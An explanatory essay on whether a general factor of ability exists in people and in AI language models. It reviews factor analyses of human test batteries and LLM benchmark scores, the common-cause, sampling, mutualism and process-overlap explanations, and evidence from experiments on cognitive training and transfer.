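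The American psychologist Louis Thurstone made the most famous case against a general factor in *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938). He analysed the scores of 240 volunteers, mostly university students in Chicago, on 56 tests. After rotating the factors, he interpreted seven of them as separate abilities: understanding words, producing words quickly, arithmetic, picturing objects in space, memory, speed of perception and reasoning. He found no need for a general factor, but Spearman reanalysed the data the next year and found one. Both descriptions could fit the same correlations, as in the six-test example.

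Thurstone's later work brought the two positions closer. In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (1941), he and Thelma Thurstone tested several hundred eighth-grade children and let the factors correlate. The factors did correlate, and the Thurstones accepted a general factor on top of the separate abilities. The choice of test-takers may have contributed to the change, because universities select students partly for general ability, so their students vary less in it than children in a city's schools. Most psychologists now accept both a general factor and separate abilities, as in the model of human abilities from which Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities.

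If the general factor depended on which tests were chosen, different test batteries should produce different general factors. Wendy Johnson and colleagues checked this in *Just One g* (2004) with 436 adults who had taken three batteries by different designers, 42 tests in all. The general factors of the three batteries correlated at 0.99 to 1.00. In *Still Just 1 g* (2008), Johnson and colleagues repeated the check with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The correlations were at least 0.95, except for some involving a battery of only four very similar puzzle tests, which fell as low as 0.77.

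These correlations are between estimated factors, after the statistical model has removed what is specific to each test. Actual scores correlate less strongly. Even if two batteries like the one in the four-test example measured exactly the same factor, their total scores would correlate at only 0.8. So Johnson's results support the view that different batteries measure the same general factor, but a person can still do noticeably better on one battery than on another. The results also leave the objection in Experimental History's essay unanswered, because the tests in all these batteries had settled ways of scoring the answers.

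Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several largely independent intelligences. His list, which later grew to eight, includes musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligence as well as verbal and mathematical. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested the idea in *Beyond g* (2006) by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight. The tests of language, mathematics, spatial ability, classifying natural things and understanding other people depended substantially on a general factor. The tests of music, bodily skill and self-knowledge depended on it much less.

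Gardner replied that most of the tests required verbal or logical skill, whatever they claimed to measure, so they would correlate even if the intelligences were separate. This is a reasonable objection to the test of understanding people, for example, if a good reader can work out the expected answer. But the theory still needs better tests that don't correlate. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of Project Spectrum Activities* (2010), Juan Luis Castejón and colleagues analysed 393 young children's scores on practical activities developed by Gardner and his collaborators. These activities were closer to what Gardner wanted, but the results didn't support fully independent abilities either.

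Gardner seems to be right about part of his list of intelligences. Musical and bodily skills are only loosely tied to the rest, and there is no evidence in people that a high general score implies much about them. Whether to call them intelligences is a matter of definition, but the definition determines whether a test battery includes them, and therefore how large its general factor will be.

### What language models' scores showed up to 2024

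*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), one of the first large factor analyses of language models, applied these methods to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. The researchers chose three factors using the Hull method, which weighs how well a factor model fits against how many factors it needs. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together, the three factors explained 82% of the variance in scores.

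Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". But they used an oblique rotation, which allows factors to correlate, and comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. Reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, and with so few models the true value could be zero. These results allow for a general factor above the three, as Thurstone's did.

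Models with extra training in following instructions tended to do better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). This suggests that a developer can raise some scores while lowering others, which is an exception to the idea that better models are better at everything. Few users would mind the loss, because people usually want chatbots to answer questions.

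The sample was very small for this kind of analysis, with barely more models than tests, and 21 of the 29 models came from three developers. The three-factor model also fitted poorly by the usual standards, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. A second method that works better with small samples grouped the tasks similarly, which gives the grouping some support but doesn't make up for the lack of independent models.

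Ilić and Gignac analyzed many more models. They started with 3,862 from the website Hugging Face in March 2024 and removed close variants, which left 591. Larger samples that included more of the variants gave similar results. Every correlation among the twelve tests was positive, from 0.35 to 0.99. They had expected four groups of abilities under a general factor, but that statistical model failed. Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model also fitted the data badly.

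The version that fit had a general factor, a smaller factor for tests of knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests. This resembles the six-test example, where a rule that keeps one factor misses a real grouping. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, which excludes what the smaller factor and the extra links explain. The first principal component of the same table would explain at least 75%.

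The models' average correlation of 0.73 is well above the human average, partly because their scores contain less measurement error, which weakens correlations. The typical test in this battery had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 means no random error, while Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Dividing each average correlation by the typical reliability roughly corrects for this, raising the human average to about 0.6 and the models' only to 0.75. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery, since none involved spatial reasoning. The verbal tests in a standard human battery have an average correlation of 0.55 to 0.60 even before correction. Together, these two differences explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

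Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning the knowledge and skill that models acquired in training. We can't distinguish the two from scores alone.

### A single factor in 156 newer models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten harder and more recent benchmarks. These covered science, mathematics, programming, long documents and following instructions, and two required models to carry out tasks over many steps. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very difficult questions from many fields. Terminal-Bench, in which the model uses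 a computer's command line, had a loading of 0.83.

This extends the positive manifold well beyond the multiple-choice questions that made up much of the 2024 battery. It doesn't show that the general factor has grown since then, because the 65.6% from 2024 and the 75% from 2026 come from different kinds of factor model. If Ilić and Gignac had reported the first component of the 2024 battery, that figure would also have been about 75%.

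If a benchmark has a loading of 0.87, the general factor explains about 75% of the variance in its scores. The part specific to that benchmark still has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) half as large as that of the scores themselves. Two models at the same level on the general factor will therefore often have noticeably different scores on that benchmark.

Haznitrama and colleagues then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which figure completes a pattern. In a search task, the test-taker keeps track of which boxes could still hide a token, and in a card-sorting task, they must notice that the sorting rule has changed. The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, so the general factor seems to extend to tasks that developers had less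 reason to train for.

The image version of Raven's matrices was an exception: scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49% of these puzzles, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for GPT-5, although Google and OpenAI's models were stronger on most other tasks. People solve about 81%. When the puzzles used strings of characters instead of figures, the best models did better than people, who solved only about 44% in a small pilot.

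With ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.7, so it's weak evidence that visual reasoning is separate from the general factor. The difference between the two versions is more informative. It suggests that a model's result depends heavily on whether it can read the picture, even though psychologists treat Raven's matrices as one of the best measures of general reasoning in people. All ten models date from 2025, and the correlation could change as developers improve how models handle images.

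### Why one analysis finds one factor and another finds eight

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and arrived at eight factors, which they call skills. Among them are general language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge, numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning. The four analyses differ in nearly every choice described above:

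| Analysis | Models | Tests | How they chose the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | A general factor and a smaller one |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | Eight uncorrelated factors |

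Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule and also required the factors to jointly explain 85% of the variance, and both choices tend to produce more factors. Their table is 60 by 44, the same size as the random example above, in which about 18 eigenvalues exceed 1 by chance. Real tests that share a lot of variance leave less room for chance eigenvalues above 1, so eight factors is not an absurd result, but parallel analysis might well have kept fewer.

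Some of the eight factors look weak. The factor for social and ethical judgement has no listed loading above 0.38, so it explains at most about 14% of the variance in any of the listed tests. In a separate analysis of models that turn text into numerical codes, Maimon and colleagues kept a sixth factor that beat random data but had no theme they could identify. A factor can therefore pass a statistical test without matching any skill a user would recognise.

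Maimon and colleagues checked that the eight factors were stable. Removing 30% of the models or any single task barely changed them, and using six or seven factors merged or lost some skills. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a few models or tasks. These checks can't establish that eight is the right number, and the researchers say they don't claim any number is uniquely correct.

The rule for keeping factors explains only part of the contrast with the 156 models, because neither rule could produce eight factors from the ten benchmarks. The 85% threshold would require at least two factors, since the first explains only 75% of the variance. Kaiser's rule would keep at most three, because the first component accounts for at least 7.5 of the total variance of 10, and the remainder is too small for more than two eigenvalues above 1.

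The tests must account for much of the rest. The ten benchmarks are mostly difficult technical work that leading developers compete on, whereas the 44 tasks also include judging the mood of film reviews, summarising news and spotting toxic comments. Several of the 60 models were older systems trained on some of these tasks. The T0 models, for instance, came close to Gemini 1.5 Pro on reading documents after training on similar material. Scores are more likely to split into several factors when the tasks are varied and the test-takers are specialised, just as adding swimmers and weightlifters to a group of all-round athletes would make fitness look less general.

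Rotation explains another part. Maimon and colleagues used varimax rotation, which keeps factors uncorrelated and spreads any general factor among them, as in the six-test table. Their results are therefore compatible with a large general factor. Their predictions also suggest that performance on different tasks overlaps a great deal. They could predict how models would do on a new task from the scores of only twelve other models, with correlations above 0.85 for tasks that resembled the rest of the battery.

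They also compared their factors with ratings from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, for the 13 models that appeared in both. The average of a model's eight skill scores correlated with its rating at 0.73, while the plain average of its task scores correlated at about 0.86. Averaging the eight skills is also a choice of weights, since it counts the thin factor for social judgement as much as general language understanding, and it is not an especially good choice for matching these ratings. Finding out how much of the eight skills is general would require looking at the largest factor before rotation, ideally with the same models tested on both the 44 tasks and the ten benchmarks.

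## Finding what causes the scores to rise together

A single general capacity could explain why four tests all correlate at 0.5, but other explanations fit equally well. Each test might draw on many small, unrelated abilities, some of which are shared with the other tests. Or separate abilities might help one another grow. Factor analysis finds the same general factor in each case, so identifying the cause requires evidence beyond one table of correlations.

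### Three ways to get a correlation of 0.5

In the common-cause explanation, the general factor is something real inside the test-taker, such as how fast the brain processes information. Two tests with loadings of 0.71 on it correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, as in the four-test example. A treatment that improved the common cause would raise every score.

According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data didn't have to be explained by one general capacity. His alternative, the sampling theory, treats the mind as a very large number of independent elements, or bonds. Each test uses a random share of them, and a person's score is the sum of the elements the test uses.

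Suppose there are N elements, each with a variance of 1 across people. A test that uses a share p₁ of them has a variance of p₁N, and a test that uses a share p₂ has a variance of p₂N. On average the two tests have p₁p₂N elements in common, and only these make their scores vary together. The correlation is therefore

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If each test uses 50 of 100 elements, chosen at random, any two tests share about 25, and their correlation is about 25/50, or 0.5. Ten such tests would all correlate with one another, yet probably no element would be common to all ten, because the chance that a given element is used in every test is about one in a thousand.

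The result matches Spearman's model exactly, because √(p₁p₂) is the product of √p₁ and √p₂. A researcher who knew nothing about the elements would find one factor, with a loading of √0.5, or 0.71, for each test. This factor corresponds to a person's total over all N elements. The tests don't correlate among people with the same total, just as they wouldn't among people with the same level of Spearman's common cause. *Measuring mental capacity* calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

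Thomson's and Spearman's models differ in what would happen if someone changed a part of the mind. Improving a common cause would raise scores on all the tests, whereas improving one of Thomson's elements would slightly raise scores only on the half of the tests that use it. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) objects that Thomson's model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and that Thomson himself denied describing how the mind physically operates. The objection would succeed if "general capacity" meant only the total over all the elements, but that definition leaves out the different effects of improving an element and improving a common cause.

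In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities correlate because each helps the others develop. A child with a large vocabulary may find it easier to reason, and a child who reasons well may find it easier to guess what new words mean. As *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains, the equations come from ecology, where they describe species that benefit one another:

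growth rate of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i.
- aᵢ sets how fast it grows.
- Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help from other abilities.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and Σ adds up this help over all the other abilities.

Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus the help from the other abilities. For two abilities that help each other equally,

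x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁

Substituting each equation into the other gives

x₁ = (K₁ + MK₂)/(1 − M²) and x₂ = (K₂ + MK₁)/(1 − M²)

Now suppose that K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally between people. Both abilities have the same divisor, so it doesn't affect the correlation. What remains has a variance proportional to 1 + M², and the two abilities vary together in proportion to 2M, because each K contributes M. So

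r = 2M/(1 + M²)

The correlation is about 0.5 when M is 0.27. A child whose own limit for vocabulary is 10 points higher than another's ends up about 10.8 points ahead in vocabulary and 2.9 points ahead in reasoning, even though her reasoning was no better to begin with. When more abilities help one another, weaker links can produce the same correlation. If all the abilities help one another equally, M needs to be only 0.16 for four abilities and 0.075 for ten.

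Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Thomson's explanation, but the overlap between tests isn't random. Processes that control attention and hold information in mind take part in many kinds of test, while verbal or spatial processes take part in only a few. Kovacs and Conway also argue that strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in another. Much simplified,

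chance of solving a verbal problem = chance that attention is sufficient × chance that verbal skill is sufficient

If the chance for attention is 0.5, raising the chance for verbal skill from 0.6 to 0.9 raises success from 30% to 45%. If the chance for attention is 0.9, the same improvement raises success from 54% to 81%. Verbal skill therefore makes more difference to people with good attention, and the theory predicts that tests will correlate less strongly among more able people. Spearman reported this pattern in 1927, and later studies have often found it. But a test that is too easy for able people can also produce it, because their scores bunch at the top.

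Kovacs and Conway conclude that the general factor summarises overlapping processes and doesn't cause anything. One could reply that a few attention processes used in nearly every test come close to what most people mean by a general capacity. The disagreement is partly about how many such processes there are, and whether improving one would raise scores on most tests or only some.

### What could separate the explanations in people

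Comparing how well the models fit people's scores reveals little about what causes the scores to rise together. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes an argument by van Bork and colleagues that any data with a positive manifold will support a model with a general factor, whether or not such a factor exists. A model with only one factor can still fail, as it did for Ilić and Gignac, but researchers then usually add smaller factors and keep the general one. The numeracy article also reports that network models, in which abilities affect one another directly, have fitted intelligence data better than two common models with a general factor. That gives mutualism some support, but investigators can adjust a network link by link, which makes a good fit easier to get.

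Studies that follow children as they grow are more promising. *Bridging Brain and Cognition* points out that mutualism predicts the positive manifold will emerge gradually, even if abilities are only weakly correlated at first. A common cause present from birth should make abilities correlate from the start. Rising correlations during childhood wouldn't settle the question, though, because they could also occur as children's test scores become more reliable and as schools teach the same children many subjects at once.

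Mutualism also predicts that a child's level in one ability affects how fast another ability grows. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites studies in which growth in vocabulary benefited reasoning about visual patterns, and vice versa. Neither Thomson's theory nor a fixed common cause requires this. But a common cause could produce the same pattern, because test scores contain error. Suppose two children get the same reasoning score, but one has a better vocabulary. She may well have a higher general capacity and have been unlucky on the reasoning test. Her next reasoning score would then tend to be higher even if vocabulary did nothing for reasoning.

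*A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) used genetic data and scores on seven short tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The number of people who took each test ranged from 11,263 to 331,679. Scores on different tests correlated weakly, at 0.23 on average. The genetic correlations, which measure how far the same DNA variants affect two tests in the same direction, averaged 0.53. A general genetic factor explained 58% of the genetic variance in the tests. It explained 95% of the genetic variance in a test of switching between numbers and letters, but 9% in reaction time.

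The same pattern appeared in a smaller Scottish study that used different tests, with an average genetic correlation of 0.52. The test scores therefore have genetic influences in common as well as circumstances, although genes can also work through circumstances, for example by affecting how long people stay at school.

The genetic factor need not be Spearman's common cause, because mutualism predicts a genetic factor too. Suppose a variant directly affects only vocabulary, raising K₁ by one point. By the equations above, vocabulary rises by 1.08 points and reasoning by 0.29, so a large enough study would link the variant to both. If unrelated sets of variants affect K₁ and K₂, and M is 0.27, the genetic correlation between the two abilities is again 0.5. Thomson's theory predicts a similar result, because a variant that improves one element affects every test that uses it. de la Fuente and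 colleagues discuss both alternatives and say they can't determine the cause of the positive manifold from their findings.

Single genetic variants may be more informative than the overall correlation. A variant that acts through a common cause should affect each test in proportion to the test's loading on the general factor. In the two-ability example, a variant that acts on vocabulary has almost four times as much effect on vocabulary as on reasoning. De la Fuente and colleagues searched the genome for departures from the proportional pattern. They found 30 regions linked to the general genetic factor, and only three of these departed significantly from the pattern. Another 21 regions departed from it but were not significantly linked to the general factor. One variant that departed from the pattern was in APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. It had little or no effect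 on a verbal and numerical reasoning test that shows little decline with age.

The 27 regions with no significant departure are weak evidence for a common cause over the simplest kind of mutualism, in which each variant affects one ability. The threshold for a departure was very strict, and two of the tests had only about 11,000 takers, so the study could easily have missed uneven effects. A variant might also affect many abilities at once, perhaps by changing how brain cells develop, which could produce an even pattern under any of the explanations. The participants were all about 40 or older, so the data don't cover how the correlations arose in childhood. Training one ability and measuring the others would be a more direct test.

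### Size, training data and release date in AI models

All these explanations could apply to language models. A model might have one general capacity, different benchmarks might draw on overlapping sets of learned skills, or learning to program might help a model learn to reason. But models also differ in size, training data and release date, and each of these could make their scores rise together.

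Training data can make scores rise together when some models learn from more or better text than others. A large collection of text from the internet contains law, mathematics and programming, so a developer who adds more of it improves the model's knowledge of all three. Krakauer suggests that overlapping collections of text could make scores correlate, but correlations come from differences between models. If all models learned from exactly the same text, the text couldn't explain why one was better than another.

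Size is easier to study because developers of open models publish it. In his Oxford master's thesis, Kearns examined 4,395 open models on 19 groups of problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions and keeping track of objects as people swap them. For each group he fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its size:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

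Here n is the number of parameters and c is the score a model would get by guessing. β is the size at which a model gets halfway from guessing to a perfect score (on the log scale), and α is how steeply scores rise around that size. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the group of problems. Kearns then subtracted the predicted scores from the real ones and recalculated the correlations. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 (62% of the total variance) to 9.34 (49%).

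So size explains part of the positive manifold, but what remains is about as strong as the positive manifold in people. Kearns nevertheless calls the dominant factor a stand-in for size. In his ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor explains 72% of the variance the tests share. He compares this with a "structured model", in which size affects several abilities and these affect scores along S-shaped curves. The three largest factors in that model explain 41%, 36% and 14%, so none dominates.

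But Kearns also fitted the S-shaped curves without size, and the largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore broke up because the curves changed shape, and adding size made almost no difference. His factors can also correlate with one another, in which case a general factor could still lie above them.

Size may be what gives an AI model general capacity, so the two aren't necessarily rival explanations. If a larger heart makes people fitter in general, adjusting their fitness scores for heart size will weaken the correlations between the scores, even though the heart is a common cause. Kearns says his model is purely observational and doesn't support causal conclusions.

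His test of prediction is more useful. He left out one group of problems at a time and estimated every model's abilities from the other 18. He then worked out how these abilities related to the missing scores among the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and used the result to predict the scores of the top 20%. These are the average squared errors on the transformed scale he used, where lower is better:

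| Prediction based on | Average error |
|---|---|
| Structured model | 1.156 |
| Principal components of the other scores | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than the principal components on 12 of the 19 groups, which could easily happen by chance, and the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from a single group of problems, about working out when a person could have done something. Both methods beat size alone by a much larger margin, which shows that an AI model's scores on other problems contain a good deal of information that its size doesn't. That would be surprising if the general factor were mostly size.

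These results are less certain than the number of models suggests. Kearns removed only models with missing scores and, unlike Ilić and Gignac, kept close variants of the same model. The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of scale, because two models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts of text. Those differences could explain some of the remaining correlation of 0.48.

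Krakauer made a similar adjustment for release date, using 19 well-known models and five benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then analysed how far each model was above or below the line. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing its effect cut the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive and averaged 0.71.

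Models that do well for their release date at one thing therefore tend to do well for it at the others. Size may partly explain this, since it can differ greatly among models released in the same month. Neither Kearns nor Krakauer controlled for size and date at the same time.

### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer also argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately on four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science:

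| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers all followed the same approach until early 2024, building larger models and training them on more data. They then began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length before answering. This is plausible, and it would matter to anyone who uses one benchmark to judge a model's other abilities. But the samples are too small to establish that there was a decline.

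With four models and four benchmarks, the first principal component always explains a large share of the variance. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so there are only three components, and the largest must explain at least a third of the variance. Chance correlations raise that share. If the four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain a little over 60% on average, so 64% is about what unrelated benchmarks would produce.

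It is also compatible with a strong general factor, because correlations from only four models are very imprecise. With four models, a correlation of 0.43 between two benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. The first period has only three models, so there are only two components, and the larger must explain at least half of the variance.

The fall from 92% to 80% is based on eight models in the earlier period and seven in the later one. With so few models, chance alone would produce a difference in correlation as large as that between 0.90 and 0.73 about four times in ten for a single pair of benchmarks. Averaging over six pairs reduces this uncertainty only a little, because the same few models contribute to all six. Krakauer found a similar fall, from 92% to 77%, with five benchmarks and seven models in each period, and he calls it "real architectural divergence".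 His statistical tests show that each period has a general factor, but they don't assess whether the factor is weaker in the later period.

Even a real fall in the correlations could occur without developers specialising. Later models score close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks, so their scores differ less. This narrower range weakens correlations even if the common cause is unchanged, as it does among students at a selective university.

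Krakauer suggests that a second factor appeared in the last period, but the eigenvalue he reports for it, 1.88, must be too high. The four benchmarks have a total variance of 4, and the first component accounts for 64% of that, which leaves only 1.44 for all the others. He acknowledges that the second factor is only a descriptive observation, because parallel analysis is impossible with so few models. In the seven analyses where he could use that method, it never supported keeping a second component.

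He also looks for specialisation beneath the general factor by removing the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlating what is left. Seven of the ten resulting correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. He interprets this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But removing the first component is enough to produce most of this negative correlation. When all the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, as they do here, the five remainders for each model must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4.

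A single pair can still be informative if its correlation is far from −0.25. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.59 after the adjustment, and school mathematics and programming at 0.53. Krakauer checked whether such correlations were stable across periods. He reasoned that a lasting pattern would reflect how the models work, while a changing one would reflect which models happened to be in the sample. Using each period's own first component, he found that the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. Each period had seven models, so the drop could be a real change or an accident of sampling.

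### One underlying ability or many separate investments

Why scores rise together matters to developers because it affects what they have to do to improve a model. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes separate work. Scores still rise together there because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of them, so a positive manifold would reflect developers' spending more than anything inside the models.

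Burnham analysed the data behind Epoch's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. He kept only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark he lists had a positive weight on it. Smaller test batteries gave larger shares, probably because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and include playing games, operating a computer and understanding video. Even half may be somewhat too high, because Burnham filled the many missing scores with estimates based on the five most similar models, which tends to make the data look more orderly than they are.

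The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model acts over many steps, such as office work or using a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very difficult mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. He takes it as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's concentration on programming and similar work had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

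The evidence is slight. A borderline component could be noise, and the ten models Burnham lists date from 2024 and 2025, so later versions may have different profiles. Even if it is real, a second component rules out only the most extreme deep world, in which developers can do nothing but raise the one ability. Claude could share a powerful general capacity with other models and still have had extra practice at office work.

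Burnham thinks developers' spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, because a company that could improve everything at once would have less reason to buy practice material for each industry. But he notes that developers might be buying this material even though training on it also improves performance on many other tasks.

Burnham proposes testing this with a benchmark for an unusual ability that wasn't covered in the models' training. If scores on it correlated strongly with the general component, that would favour the deep world, since no developer would have paid to train that ability. The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to ten models come close to this, and most of them correlated with ordinary benchmarks. But developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that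 benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the available ones a biased sample.

Even a strong correlation would leave some doubt, because a larger budget could improve skills that nobody aimed at. To rule that out, an investigator would have to train a model on one kind of task and compare it with an otherwise identical model. The result would matter for forecasts of AI progress. Work on a few tasks would improve performance on tasks no developer had considered in a deep world, while in a contingent world Burnham expects models to keep improving across the board only as long as developers can afford each improvement.

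## Testing whether people's gains on one task carry over to others

A correlation between people's performance on two tasks can't establish transfer from one to the other. Chess masters are more intelligent on average than other people, as Sala and Gobet note in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), but intelligent people may be more likely to become good at chess. To find out whether chess makes people more intelligent, a researcher has to teach it to people who wouldn't otherwise have learned it and see what else improves.

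Psychologists call transfer near when the two tasks are closely related and far when they are only loosely related. In an example from *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022), studying algebra to get better at geometry would be near transfer, and studying it to get better at Chinese would be far transfer. In much of the research, people train their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In the n-back task, a common exercise, trainees see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. Doing better at 3-back after practising 2-back is near transfer, and doing better on an intelligence test is far transfer.

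### What a training experiment needs

Researchers usually express the effect of training as

effect = (trained group's gain − control group's gain) / standard deviation before training

Suppose the trained group goes from solving 20 puzzles to 24, the control group goes from 20 to 22, and the standard deviation is 5. The effect is (4 − 2)/5, or 0.4 standard deviations. On an IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15, that would be 6 points.

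The control group improves because people tend to do better the second time they take a test. People may also try harder if they believe they have had useful training, so the control group needs an activity about as demanding and convincing as the training. This is called an active control. Gobet and Sala describe a laboratory in Padua that reported medium to large benefits from a memory exercise for older adults, even on tests quite unlike the exercise. The laboratory's control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives. Another study compared the same exercise with a demanding visual search task and found a little near transfer and no far transfer.

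Researchers should assign people to training at random, because those who choose to train may already be more motivated or more able. They also need several tests of each ability, since a higher score on one test could reflect skill at that test alone. Finally, they should test everyone again months later, because a gain could fade or take time to spread to other abilities.

Most experiments are also too small. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, found that the typical group had about 20 people. A study with groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, a study needs about 175 people per group, and for an effect of 0.1 it needs nearly 1,600. Researchers therefore rely on meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more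 weight to the precise ones.

### Telling a general gain from a specific one

Suppose training raises scores on one test by 0.5 standard deviations, and the test has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor. If the whole gain came from a rise in the general factor, that factor must have risen by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 standard deviations. Scores on every other test should then rise by 0.71 times that test's loading. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) uses the same principle to judge the effects of schooling. The table compares this case with one in which the gain is specific to the trained test, and with a mixed case in which the general factor rises by 0.2 and the rest of the gain is specific.

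| | Loading | Purely general gain | Purely specific gain | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained test | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second test | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Third test | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.08 |

Results on the trained test look the same in all three cases, so only the untrained tests can distinguish them, and those tests have to be varied. Someone who learns to remember digits by grouping them into dates will do better on every test of remembering digits. A researcher could mistake this for a better memory unless they also tested something else, such as remembering a shopping list.

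### Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments

The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth described experiments of this kind in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). Five people practised marking every word containing both e and s on printed pages. Before and after practising, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of capitals. Eight other people took three of these tests twice without practising in between.

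In a related experiment, one person practised marking verbs for about 250 minutes. His time fell by 30%, and his errors fell from 22 to 11. When he marked other parts of speech, his time fell by only 4% and his errors rose from 15 to 50. The eight people who hadn't practised took 5 to 14% less time on their second attempt, although they also missed more words. His small gain in speed is therefore no evidence that his practice carried over.

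Some results were more favourable to the idea that gains carry over. After practising on French verbs and on words containing a and t, another person took a third less time to mark words with other pairs of letters. But she made 33 errors instead of 7, and Thorndike and Woodworth had no way to weigh her greater speed against the extra errors. The five people who practised on e and s improved most in accuracy on two other pairs, s-p and e-r, when the pages looked like the practice pages.

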